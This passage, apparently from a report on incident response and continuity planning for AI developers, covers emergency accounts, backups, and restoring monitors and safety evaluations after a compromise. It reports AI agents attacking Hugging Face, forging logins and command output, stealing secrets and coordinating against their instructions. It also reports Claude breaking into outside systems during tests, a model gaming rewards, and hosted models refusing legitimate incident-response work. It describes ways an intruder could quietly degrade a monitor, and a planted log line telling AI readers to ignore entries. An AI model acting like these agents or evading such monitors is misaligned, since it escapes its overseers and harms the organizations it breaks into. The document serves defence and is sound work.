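4. **A call-back.** Anyone who receives an unexpected call hangs up and dials the printed number. This defeats a caller who fakes the number on the screen.
5. **A code word.** Each person has a printed sheet of numbered words. The lead asks for word 14, say, and both cross it out, so someone who overheard it cannot use it again.
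6. **A roll call.** The lead reads out the names on every call and removes any participant who can't be identified.
7. **A fixed meeting point.** If the channel fails, or someone suspects that an intruder is listening, everyone goes to an agreed room at the next full hour.

The call-back and the code word protect against different attacks. An intruder who persuades the phone company to move a responder's number to another phone will receive the call-back, but won't have the printed sheet with the code word. If an intruder has photographed the sheet, the call-back still reaches the real responder. Recognizing a colleague's voice is no longer enough, because software can imitate it.

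Choosing a meeting point is difficult for companies whose staff work from home. TechFinitive's *Writing down your incident response plans isn’t the cyber-antichrist of secure strategies* points out that some companies' staff have never shared an office and have no physical processes to fall back on. A practitioner in the article recommended agreeing on channels that don't all depend on one provider. A remote company can name a hotel or another firm's office in each city where several responders live, and a conference line from an unrelated provider for the other responders.

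If checking each person's identity takes a minute, a first call with 12 people starts 12 minutes late, which is too long when agents are still running. This is another reason to let the stop officer halt work without asking anyone, while the others check identities.

### Ireland's health service, Meta and OpenAI

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted many of the Irish health service's systems with the Conti ransomware. The service switched off all its IT to contain the attack, and lost email and its networked phones. Staff continued with pen and paper and whatever phones still worked. The independent review by the consultancy PwC (2021) found that response teams had no prepared list of which clinical systems to restore first, so they lost time working out their priorities. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but the recovery took about four months.

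The review also says that the day before the encryption, the antivirus supplier emailed the service's security team about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, and the team asked for the servers to be restarted. An offline plan wouldn't have made up for that mistake, but a first-hour page might have prompted someone to ask whether an intruder was present.

On 4 October 2021, Meta, the owner of Facebook, had an outage that was not caused by an attack. A command during routine maintenance disconnected the network between its data centres, and its DNS servers then withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to reach them. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for about six hours. *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021), Meta's engineering account, explains that the loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools engineers needed for the repair. Meta's separate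 emergency network was down as well. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them further. The New York Times reported that some employees' badges no longer opened doors.

On 11 December 2024, an outage disrupted ChatGPT and other OpenAI services for more than four hours and locked engineers out of the system they needed to fix it. They had installed new software to collect measurements from Kubernetes, which manages OpenAI's containers. On large clusters, the software made so many requests that it overwhelmed the Kubernetes control plane. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, engineers identified the problem within minutes, but they needed the control plane to remove the software, and it no longer responded. They eventually regained access by shrinking clusters, blocking requests to the control plane and giving it more capacity. OpenAI promised to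 build an emergency route that would always let engineers reach the control plane.

The engineers at Meta and OpenAI had valid accounts and were locked out by accidental faults. An intruder could cause the same lockout on purpose and interfere with the repair.

### Storing, using and auditing emergency accounts

An emergency account is a sealed, separately stored administrator login for use when normal login fails or can't be trusted. It has to work without the company's login service, DNS and network, or it will fail when they do, as Meta's emergency network did. It also needs a route to the control plane that other traffic cannot fill up. OpenAI's engineers lacked such a route in 2024, so a correct password would not have helped them. For a data centre, the equivalent includes a mechanical key and a guard who knows whom to let in.

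Microsoft recommends that companies using its login service keep at least two emergency accounts that don't belong to any particular person. It advises them to raise an alert whenever one is used and to test the accounts at least every 90 days. A company can protect each account with a PIN and a hardware key, a small device that proves the holder's identity.

Storing the key and PIN in separate safes makes theft harder, but it also gives staff two chances to be locked out. Suppose staff can't reach a given safe in an emergency 5% of the time, and a thief has a 1% chance of opening it. If the safes are independent, the results are:

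| Arrangement | Staff cannot log in | A thief can log in |
|---|---|---|
| Key and PIN in one safe | 5% | 1% |
| Key and PIN in two safes | 9.8% | 0.01% |
| Two accounts, each split between two safes | 1.0% | 0.02% |

The last arrangement is the best compromise, five times as reliable as a single safe and about 50 times as hard to steal from. The advantage shrinks if all four safes are in one building, because a fire or a failed badge system would then block access to both accounts.

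Two people should open the safes together and write the time, the reason and their names on a paper log. One of them types on a clean laptop from one of the safes while the other watches. They should use the account only to restore normal access or stop work. Afterwards, someone replaces the PIN, reseals the key and checks what the account changed.

Auditing is fairly easy because legitimate use is rare. Every login should page the incident lead and the keeper of monitoring over a separate channel. An auditor should compare the login record with the paper log each month, because a login missing from the paper log means someone else has the account.

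The sealed annex should also list the real emergency accounts, because in a clean-up like OpenAI's on 20 July, a tired engineer could mistake one for an account that agents had created and delete it. Replacing a stolen signing key requires an account whose logins can't be forged with that key, so the accounts that can replace signing keys should belong to a separate login system.

### How Hugging Face investigated its breach

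Responders with working phones and logins still have to find out what happened. Hugging Face had to reconstruct about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents took 7,677 of those actions on 11 July alone. Most failed, and the few that mattered were hidden among them.

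While cutting off the intrusion, Hugging Face staff retrieved part of the evidence from a code sandbox at another company, which the agents had taken over and used to direct the attack. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian reposts the company's explanation that staff matched the sandbox's logs with records from Hugging Face's own platform. This was a wise precaution because agents in the same ExploitGym runs had been practising how to forge command output.

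Staff first gave the logs to hosted models, which run on a provider's servers. Staff had to include large amounts of real attack code in their requests, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this happened because the safeguards cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

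Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Hugging Face ran analysis agents based on GLM-5.2 over more than 17,000 logged events to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The logs and the credentials in them never left Hugging Face's systems.

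The agents had split up, compressed and encrypted much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs recovered only 25% of the exposed secrets, and Hugging Face staff found four times as many once they had reproduced the encryption key.

Hugging Face claims the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody outside the company has checked this, and it can't refer to the whole investigation, since the detailed timeline appeared two weeks after the attack ended. The company also credits AI-based sorting of alerts with detecting the intrusion. But according to noze's summary, its security tools had raised several signals during the attack, and nobody gave them high enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that severe ones page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

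### Refusals and access for responders

In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that responders need tools that won't refuse to examine malicious code or get their account flagged during an attack. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, went further and called the case a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform. Delangue's company depends on open models, so he has an interest in the argument, but others have had the same trouble. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media, in *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, that he still uses the older Opus 4.6 for security work because newer models increasingly block it.

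METR provides better evidence because it had no open model to promote. Its investigators were working inside OpenAI, with the company's consent and its own model, but the model's safeguards against hacking still hindered them at first. OpenAI then gave them access to the model without those safeguards, and METR called this access crucial.

Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow from this. A criminal can also claim to be investigating an attack, and a provider usually can't tell from the text of a request whether the claim is true. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that it was passing its feedback on to the providers. METR's case suggests a narrower remedy, in which the provider verifies who the responder is and then lifts the restriction.

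Broadly similar programmes already existed in July. SC Media mentions OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which limit the most capable hacking models to approved users. For incident response, a developer needs approval before an attack, and that approval should let it upload real malicious code without risking its account. The developer could test this every few months by submitting samples from an old incident.

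Even with approved access, responders send evidence and live credentials to another company, and they can lose that access suddenly. In June, the US government used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The provider may also be involved in the incident. Hugging Face did not know in mid-July whose model was behind the attack. If it had used a hosted OpenAI model for its analysis, it would have sent the evidence to the company whose agents had broken in.

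### When the suspect model is the investigator

METR knowingly accepted a similar conflict when it relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts of the July attack, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Having people read the transcripts instead was hardly practical. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained three million tokens, one person reading at the pace used earlier would need about 195,000 hours, or more than 100 working years.

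The analysis agents worked in large teams, with some directing others, and produced well over a thousand pages. METR's staff checked what they could but often had to defer to the agents. METR says this led to three weaknesses: errors that nobody caught, bias in the agents' summaries, and the possibility that the agents lied.

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and METR took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

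Bias may be harder to spot, because every fact in a biased summary can be correct. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another agent to review the case, that agent suggested the summary may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

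METR noticed no deliberate lies, but wasn't confident it would have detected them. It also worried that reading about agents working together against their instructions might encourage the model to do the same, though there is no evidence that this happened. Still, a company investigating its own model shouldn't let the model decide which passages people read, because people can't become suspicious of passages they never see.

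A model from another developer can check the suspect model's work. Suppose the suspect model finds 40 violations in a set of logs, the other developer's model finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The suspect model found 24 of those 30, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all violations, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so both models missed about four. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

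The estimate is too low if both models overlook the same kinds of violation, and it leaves out any that neither model can recognize. The six violations that only the unrelated model found are worth reading closely, because if they all concern the suspect model's own behaviour, bias is a more likely explanation than chance. People should also read a random sample of the original logs, including passages that both models classified as harmless.

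An open-weight model running on the developer's machines would suit this purpose. The developer could use it without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor, and it would still be available after an order to stop all the developer's own models.

### Testing a standby model

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. noze adds that the response plan should name the model. The vetting should use the exact version that staff will run, because compressing a model to save memory can make it less accurate. Hugging Face used a compressed version of GLM-5.2.

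A developer can first test how often the model refuses to help by giving it real attack code from a closed incident. To test accuracy next, staff can hide known violations in old logs, including some that are split up and encrypted as in July, and count how many the model finds and how many false ones it reports. They need both counts because a model that reports everything as suspicious would find every violation but be useless.

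The model also must not follow instructions that appear in the evidence, such as a log line telling any AI reader to ignore the next hour of entries. Testers should plant such lines and check that the model reports them instead of following them. As a further precaution, the model should have read-only access to copies of the logs and no connection to anything else.

Developers can easily overestimate how much text a standby server can process. Suppose a company's server processes 10,000 tokens a second. If each of Hugging Face's 17,600 actions took up 2,000 tokens, the server could process them all in about an hour. The 3.9 billion tokens assumed for METR's transcripts would take four and a half days. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed METR, 400 million tokens a minute, the same transcripts would take about ten minutes. A developer that runs thousands of agents therefore needs either a large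 reserve of trusted machines or a simple filter that selects what the model processes first.

Smaller companies may not be able to afford this. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one person asked whether defenders without a large server were helpless. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", probably Nvidia's small desktop computers, with enough room for forensic work. Four may have enough memory, but the commenter didn't say how fast the model would read text on them. Several companies could share a standby server, as long as they don't all need it in the same week.

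Staff should also test that the model starts with the network unplugged, because a server that needs the company login or downloads a package at startup will fail when those systems are unavailable. They should record a fingerprint of the model's files and store it elsewhere, so that they can tell whether anyone has changed the files. The fingerprint can't reveal a fault already present when the company downloaded the model, such as a tendency to miss certain attacks. Only the planted violations can expose such a fault, and only if the testers happen to include the right kind.

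A standby model that will analyse any attack can probably also help plan one, so agents that break into its server would gain an assistant that doesn't refuse. The developer should keep the server switched off between tests, encrypt the model's files, and store the key in one of the safes with the emergency accounts.

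## Backups and the restoration of safety evaluations

Once responders know what an intruder changed, they must restore monitoring and evaluations from clean copies. AI developers already restore models this way. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, had learned to game its rewards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour, and changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn it again. Developers also need clean copies of monitor prompts and test answer keys, but these are easier to forget because they are small and aren't sold as products.

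### What to copy

A developer needs copies of at least the items below. The objectives are illustrative, and the items that have to return soonest come first.

| Item | Recovery time objective | Recovery point objective | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors' prompts, rules and alert thresholds | 1 hour | Every change | The monitor runs but flags the wrong things |
| Monitor models | 4 hours | Every version in use | Only simple rules remain |
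| Configurations, such as network rules and access lists | 4 hours | Every change | Staff rebuild from memory and may reopen old gaps |
| Software images and their fingerprints | 8 hours | Every release | Nobody can tell a genuine image from a substitute |
| Logs | 24 hours | 5 minutes | The investigation has gaps |
| Evaluation tasks and answer keys | 3 days | Every version | Staff cannot test new models |
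| Baseline results | 3 days | Every finished run | Staff cannot tell whether a restored test works as before |

Logs have one of the strictest recovery point objectives because nobody can recreate lost entries. Restoring old logs can wait a day, but new logging has to start as soon as the monitor does.

The size of the data also affects how often it can be copied and how quickly it can be restored. Prompts, thresholds and fingerprints fit on a memory stick, so copying them after every change is easy. Logs can be much larger. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection carries at most 108 terabytes a day, so a developer with 500 terabytes of logs would need more than four and a half days to restore them all and should start with the most recent.

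Recovery times also depend on each other. A monitor that needs the company's login service can't be restored in an hour if that service takes a day. The developer can either build a version of the monitor that starts without the login service or set the monitor's recovery objective to a day.

### Maersk's last domain controller

The Danish shipping company Maersk had backups when the NotPetya malware reached it through Ukrainian tax software in June 2017, but it almost lost the means to use them. Andrew Powell, who later became Maersk's security chief, said in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* that most of the damage happened in seven minutes.

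*NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), describes Maersk's recovery from the malware of the same name. Staff found backups for most individual servers, but the malware had also wiped about 150 domain controllers, the servers that determine who may use which systems. Without one of them, staff had no easy way to recover the company's data. Maersk had set up the controllers to restore one another, which works when one server breaks, but the malware reached every connected controller and no separate copy existed.

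One controller survived because a power cut had disconnected its office. Steinberg and colleagues place the office in Ghana, but Powell and Adam Banks both say it was in Lagos. Lagos seems more likely because Banks ran the recovery, while the case study by Steinberg and colleagues draws heavily on press accounts. Banks estimated in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* that the surviving drive saved as much as four weeks.

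Even with the drive, restoring the directory of users and computers took nine days. Powell thought companies should aim for 24 hours, because they can't repair anything else until the directory is back. Maersk had also kept the index of its backups on a server that was infected, and it couldn't buy enough USB sticks to send a clean software build to its offices. An AI developer can avoid both problems by keeping a printed catalogue of its backups and a stock of blank USB sticks.

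It is easy to mistake synchronized copies of a monitor's settings for backups. If a central repository sends the alert threshold to every cluster, an intruder who raises it in the repository changes it on every cluster within seconds, and none of those copies can be used to restore the correct value.

### Copies an intruder cannot reach

NotPetya's makers designed it to destroy online backups, according to Powell, and criminals now do the same. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on investigations by its security business Mandiant, reports that ransomware groups shifted in 2025 to actively targeting backup systems, login services and the software that manages virtual machines. Ransomware accounted for 13% of Mandiant's investigations that year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant sells incident response,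 and its cases come from organizations that needed an investigation, so they are good evidence that attackers target backups but a poor guide to how often an average company's backups fail.

*The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), based on a survey commissioned by the security company Sophos, gives some idea of how well backups work after a ransomware attack. The survey covered 2,158 organizations that had suffered such an attack, 1,214 of which had data encrypted. Of those 1,214, 66% used backups to recover data, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom and got data back. These figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% did both, perhaps because their backups were incomplete or slow. The survey's data are self-reported, and Sophos sells protection against ransomware.

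An offline backup, such as a tape in a safe, has no connection to any network. An immutable backup can stay connected, but the storage system blocks anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting it for a fixed period. Immutable storage can accept new data every few minutes, which suits logs and configurations, but it depends on the provider's software and accounts. If an intruder deletes the backup's encryption key, the data remains intact but unreadable.

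An offline copy avoids these weaknesses until someone connects it for an update. In an interview with USENIX, an association for computing professionals, a practitioner whose backup stores had been destroyed admitted assuming that it was acceptable to connect the offline copy for a few days a year.

A useful offline copy needs updating much more often than that, so the developer should rotate several disks. Suppose it has five and connects one each week. An intrusion lasting 23 days spans at most four backups, so at least one disk stays disconnected throughout. Its data will be between 23 and 30 days old, which is recent enough for an answer key but not for logs, so the developer needs both kinds of backup.

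Both also need separate logins and administrators, as log storage does. The jobs that write backups should not be able to delete them. Shortening the protection period should require two people, neither of whom administers the research environment. The developer should keep the backup passwords out of the ordinary secrets store, since the July agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems.

Powell insisted in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* that companies also need a routine for checking that their offline backups work. A developer could pick one item from its inventory at random each month, restore it on an isolated machine and time the restoration.

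### How long to keep copies

Suppose a developer copies its systems every day and deletes each copy after 14 days. In the July incident, agents became administrators of OpenAI's package repository on 26 June. If a developer with this schedule confirmed such a compromise only on 19 July, 23 days later, its oldest copy would date from 5 July, so every copy would have been made after the intruder got in.

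OpenAI had found a first administrator-level compromise on 5 July, when a 14-day backup history would still have reached back to 21 June. The last clean copy would have expired around 10 July. Whoever opens an incident should therefore suspend the deletion of backups at once. This requires only some extra storage, and the developer can resume deletion if the alarm proves false.

Even a longer backup history may be too short, depending on what counts as a clean backup. The dates below come from the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

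| A clean copy must be older than | Date | Days before 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' administrator rights | 26 June | 23 |
| Their first requests to outside addresses through the repository | 26 May | 54 |
| Their first post on the message board | 12 May | 68 |
| The first file they left on the server | 20 April | 90 |

A 30-day history covers only the first row. It would be enough to undo the changes agents made as administrators, but the restored server would still contain their messages, which later agents could read and build on.

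Figures from other intrusions also suggest that a 14-day backup history is too short. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 to 14 days, so in about half of intrusions a 14-day history would hold no clean copy. Help Net Security reports a median of 25 days when the victim learned of the intrusion from someone else.

Keeping every daily copy for a year would mean storing 365. A schedule that needs less storage keeps daily copies for 14 days, weekly ones for 13 weeks and monthly ones for a year, or at most 39 copies. If the weekly copies date from Sundays, the last clean copy in the example would be from 21 June. Staff would lose five days of legitimate changes from before the break-in, as well as everything after it. That is acceptable for configurations, but the developer shouldn't thin out its logs this way, because each day's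 logs contain events that no other copy has.

### The order of restoration

After a compromise, a developer should restore its systems in this order:

1. Isolate the compromised systems from the network without erasing them. At Maersk, disconnecting the global network took about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues, while Banks put the whole shutdown at six to eight.
2. Replace credentials. Staff should revoke the old ones at once, create new ones on a clean machine and install them only on rebuilt systems, because an intruder who is still on an old system could read them.
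3. Rebuild the systems from verified sources. Staff install software from its publisher or an offline copy and compare its fingerprint with one from a separate store.
4. Restore data, such as settings, tasks, results and logs. Staff should leave out programs and caches, since they can reinstall the programs and the caches will refill.
5. Test everything while it is still isolated, including the routes the intruder used.
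6. Reconnect one system at a time, starting with monitoring and ending with AI agents.

The second step has to include the keys that sign logins. Microsoft's *Appendix A*, a procedure for recovering a company's directory, includes resetting the password of "krbtgt", an account whose secret protects the login tickets for the whole network. Without this reset, an intruder who has stolen the secret can keep forging logins after the rebuild. Agents forged a login in a similar way on 19 July, using OpenAI's signing key.

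For the third step, requesting an image by its fingerprint is safer than requesting it by name. In July, a job that requested one trusted test image by name from OpenAI's repository could have received an agent's substitute. If the job had used the original's fingerprint and checked the result against it, it would have rejected the substitute.

Rebuilding infected machines can be faster than cleaning them. At Maersk, Banks chose to rebuild the Windows systems instead of waiting for antivirus companies to find a way to clean them, and estimated that this saved eight to ten days. Another reason to rebuild after a compromise involving AI agents is that staff may not recognize everything the agents left behind.

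The fifth step is easy to underestimate because a clean backup still has the old flaws. A backup of OpenAI's repository from 25 June would have contained no administrator accounts created by agents, but it would have had the flaw that agents used to become administrators the next day. Staff have to repair the restored copy before they reconnect it. OpenAI's failed rebuild in early July showed that they should also keep the agents switched off until they understand how the agents got in.

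A full restoration takes days, but the objective for a monitor's settings is one hour. The developer can still meet it by running a copy of the monitor from the start on reserve machines with their own credentials.

### Retesting a monitor

A restored monitor may run without errors and still perform worse than before. To check, the developer needs a stored set of examples and a record of how the monitor handled each one.

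Suppose the monitor caught 470 of 500 stored violations before the compromise and catches 440 of the same 500 afterwards. Its miss rate has doubled from 6% to 12%. The inputs are identical, so harder examples can't explain the change. Some monitors' answers vary slightly between runs, but that is unlikely to explain it either. Even if the restored monitor caught all 30 violations it used to miss and missed 60 it used to catch, an imbalance that large would arise by chance only about one time in 500.

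Staff should look for a changed model, prompt or threshold. They can compare the fingerprints of the model's files and the prompt with the stored ones, and read the threshold from both configurations. If the stored records are incomplete, the scores for individual examples can help. Say the monitor scores each example from 0 to 100 and used to flag everything above 70:

- If someone raised the threshold to 80, the scores are the same as before, and all 30 lost examples score between 70 and 80.
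- If the model changed, scores probably differ across the whole set.
- If the prompt changed, the losses may be mostly of one kind, such as agents leaving messages for each other.

The cause may be innocent, such as an engineer compressing the model to fit on a reserve machine, or a new input length limit cutting off the end of long transcripts. Staff shouldn't just lower the threshold until the monitor catches 470 again, because they would probably get more false alarms and the 470 might not include the violations that matter most. Running the monitor on 500 harmless examples as well would reveal any rise in false alarms.

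The total can also hide sabotage. An intruder might add a line to the monitor's prompt that makes it ignore one internal service. If only five of the 500 examples involve that service, the number caught falls only from 470 to 465, which looks like ordinary variation. Comparing the results example by example would show that all five newly missed examples involve that service.

The examples and the old results have to come from a clean backup. If an intruder changed the recorded result from 470 to 440, the damaged monitor would pass. Staff should also add new examples, including violations from the recent incident, because someone who read the stored set could have tuned the monitor to pass it.

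Until staff can explain the drop, they should treat the monitor as degraded and limit the work it covers.

### Which evaluation results still count

Rerunning every evaluation after a compromise would be slow and mostly unnecessary. Whether an earlier result is still usable depends on when the test ran and what the intruder could access.

| Result | Usable? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished before the compromise, with a fingerprint stored elsewhere | Yes | Check the fingerprint |
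| Finished before the compromise, but stored only where the intruder had access | Perhaps | Compare it with a clean backup, or rerun a random sample |
| Run during the compromise on affected systems | Not for decisions about safeguards | Rerun the test on rebuilt systems |
| Scored by a grader that failed its retest | Not the score, but perhaps the transcripts | Grade the transcripts again |
| Run after the answers leaked | No | Write new tasks first |

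The developer should start with results just below a threshold for dangerous capability, where a falsely low score would leave a model without protections it needs. A score wrongly above the threshold is less urgent, though such errors may be common. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report a study by the AI company Dreadnode that found leading models routinely cheat on hacking tests, so companies may be overstating what their models can do.

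Leaked answers are hard to detect from a score alone, but a model that suddenly solves several tasks no model had solved before may have seen the answers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Answers to all 198 would add 22 percentage points to a model's score.

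A developer may also delete tasks that seem impossible. Anthropic now wants evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often act outside their permitted limits when it isn't. But removing impossible tasks raises a model's score even if the model hasn't improved. A model that solves 350 of ExploitGym's tasks scores 39% on the full set and 50% if the developer removes the 198 unsolved ones. The developer has to recalculate old baselines on the reduced set before comparing them with new scores.

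In April 2026, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, after flawed environments began appearing faster than staff could fix them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments and required each repaired one to pass a new certification before reuse. A developer could put restored evaluations through a similar process. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the people who certify an evaluation shouldn't be under pressure to get it running again.

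### Anthropic's halt in July 2026

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026 because it could no longer be sure that they were contained. Its review, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, and covered 141,006 stored runs in which Anthropic's model Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts and stopped the evaluations the same day.

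By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. Claude had broken into the systems of three organizations while working in or with a test environment belonging to Irregular, the outside evaluator. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it actually did.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least 85 days passed before Anthropic found them. If Anthropic had deleted transcripts after 60 days, it could not have found them in this review. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic "found these hacks because they started looking for them". Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

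Anthropic's own cyber evaluations resumed after a brief pause. Those run by outside partners resumed before 31 August, so they were suspended for at most 39 days. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. Organizations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

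- They run tests without internet access by default and verify this before every evaluation.
- Before testing begins, they have the model try to break out of the environment under close supervision.
- They state in the prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- They monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

These conditions address the fault that Anthropic found, since checking for internet access before each test would probably have caught it. The halt was also quick, but it meant that outside partners could not test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's own tests filled part of that gap, but they aren't an independent check.

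### Evaluators as standby capacity

Outside evaluators might be able to take over if a developer loses its own evaluation systems. In Anthropic's case, the fault was in an outside environment, and the internal tests resumed first. Developers and outside evaluators can therefore back each other up, as long as they don't share the same dependencies.

Outside evaluators have their own staff, computers and tasks, which an intruder at the developer can't reach directly, but they still need access to the model. If they use it through the developer's servers, a compromise there can cut them off or cause them to test the wrong model without knowing it. If they hold their own copy, they can keep working, but a thief has another place to steal the model from.

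Outside environments can also be less secure. Anthropic admitted that its work on monitoring and containment had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute and its US counterpart already work with Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Existing partners are better candidates for standby work than new ones because they have already agreed on access and know the models.

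An outside team's capacity would also be limited. If it could do 2,000 runs a day, repeating 141,006 would take about 70 days, so it could cover only the most important tests. Several developers might need the team at once if the same flawed software had affected them all.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer and add independent judgement to its evaluations. They can see raw transcripts, question staff and judge which results to trust, much as METR's investigators did during their six days at OpenAI. But they add few spare machines, and if they use the company's login and network, a compromise locks them out along with everyone else.

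A developer could make standby evaluators more useful by having an outside team run 50 important tests every quarter, on the team's own computers and with its own copies of the tasks. This keeps access, contracts and software in working order. It also gives the outside team a record of results that an intruder at the developer can't alter. If the developer's restored system later scores a model at 20% on tests where the outside team recorded 40%, staff know something is wrong.

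### Copies and the risk of theft

Every extra copy of a model gives a thief another target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, is a report from RAND, an American research organization. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely controlled systems, with fewer people allowed to use them. Gekker and colleagues treat theft and sabotage as a single priority, but extra copies help against sabotage while making theft easier.

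Developers have mostly been reducing access. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and OpenAI removed spare copies of the models involved in the July attack.

A simple calculation helps to decide how many copies to keep. Suppose each storage site has a 1% chance of theft per year and a 5% chance that its copy is unusable when needed, all independently:

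| Copies | Chance that someone steals one | Chance that none is usable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.01% |

The second copy cuts the risk of loss by 4.75 percentage points and adds about one point to the risk of theft. It is worth having unless theft would be nearly five times as bad as loss. The third copy makes sense only if theft would be less than about a quarter as bad as loss.

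For a developer's most capable model, theft may well be more than five times as bad as losing the weights. A developer that loses the weights has to pay to train the model again, but it cannot undo the theft of a model that could be used to attack hospitals. If theft is that much worse, keeping a second unprotected copy would be a mistake. For a monitor, the developer can often choose a weaker model, whose theft would do less harm, or an open-weight model, which is already public, and keep several copies of it.

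The other items in the inventory also differ in how secret they need to be. The developer needs to encrypt monitors' prompts and answer keys and keep few copies of them. The fingerprints of software images reveal almost nothing, so the developer could store them with several outside organizations, which would make them very hard to falsify.

Encryption makes the choice easier, as long as the developer keeps the key away from the copy. The developer can split the key into three parts so that any two restore it and one alone is useless. If each of three keyholders is unreachable 5% of the time, staff fail to restore the key 0.7% of the time. If a thief has a 1% chance of getting each part, the thief has about a 0.03% chance of getting two, and must still steal the encrypted copy. As with the safes for emergency accounts, the parts should be in different buildings.

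Backing up a model creates its own risk because it involves moving a very large file out of the cluster, as stealing the model would. Anthropic's clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and a permanent exception for backups would give an intruder a way to get the model out. Instead, two people could carry an encrypted drive to the cluster, copy the model onto it and take it to a safe.

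A developer may also want to delete a model completely, as OpenAI might with the one that led the July attack. An immutable backup can't be deleted until its fixed period ends. But if each model's backups are encrypted with a key used only for that model, the developer can make them all unreadable by destroying every part of the key.

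## Continuity rules in finance, electricity and healthcare

The recovery times suggested so far are illustrative. In other industries, regulators set some recovery times and make companies set and defend others. A control centre of the North American electricity grid has two hours to move to its backup, and a European clearing house has two hours to recover its critical functions. British banks choose their own limits and have to justify them. American hospitals must have a plan, but there is no deadline by which they must recover.

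### Control centres of the electricity grid

Operators in a control centre watch the flow of power through the grid and adjust power stations and lines to keep supply equal to demand. If their screens fail, electricity keeps flowing for a while, but nobody can see a fault develop or correct it. An AI developer that loses its monitors while its agents keep running is in a similar position, so the grid's rule is the closest match for keeping safety functions running.

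The rule is standard EOP-008-2, NERC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the grid's reliability standards, and its board adopted this version in 2017. It applies to the organizations that oversee a whole region (reliability coordinators), keep supply and demand in balance (balancing authorities) or run the high-voltage lines (transmission operators). Each needs a plan for continuing its work after losing its main control centre:

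- The backup has to be fully working within two hours of the loss.
- The plan has to explain how staff will manage the risk to the grid during those two hours, who does what, and whom they notify.
- It also has to state who has the authority to decide on the move.
- Operators keep a copy of the plan at the main site and another at the backup.
- The main site and the backup may not depend on each other.
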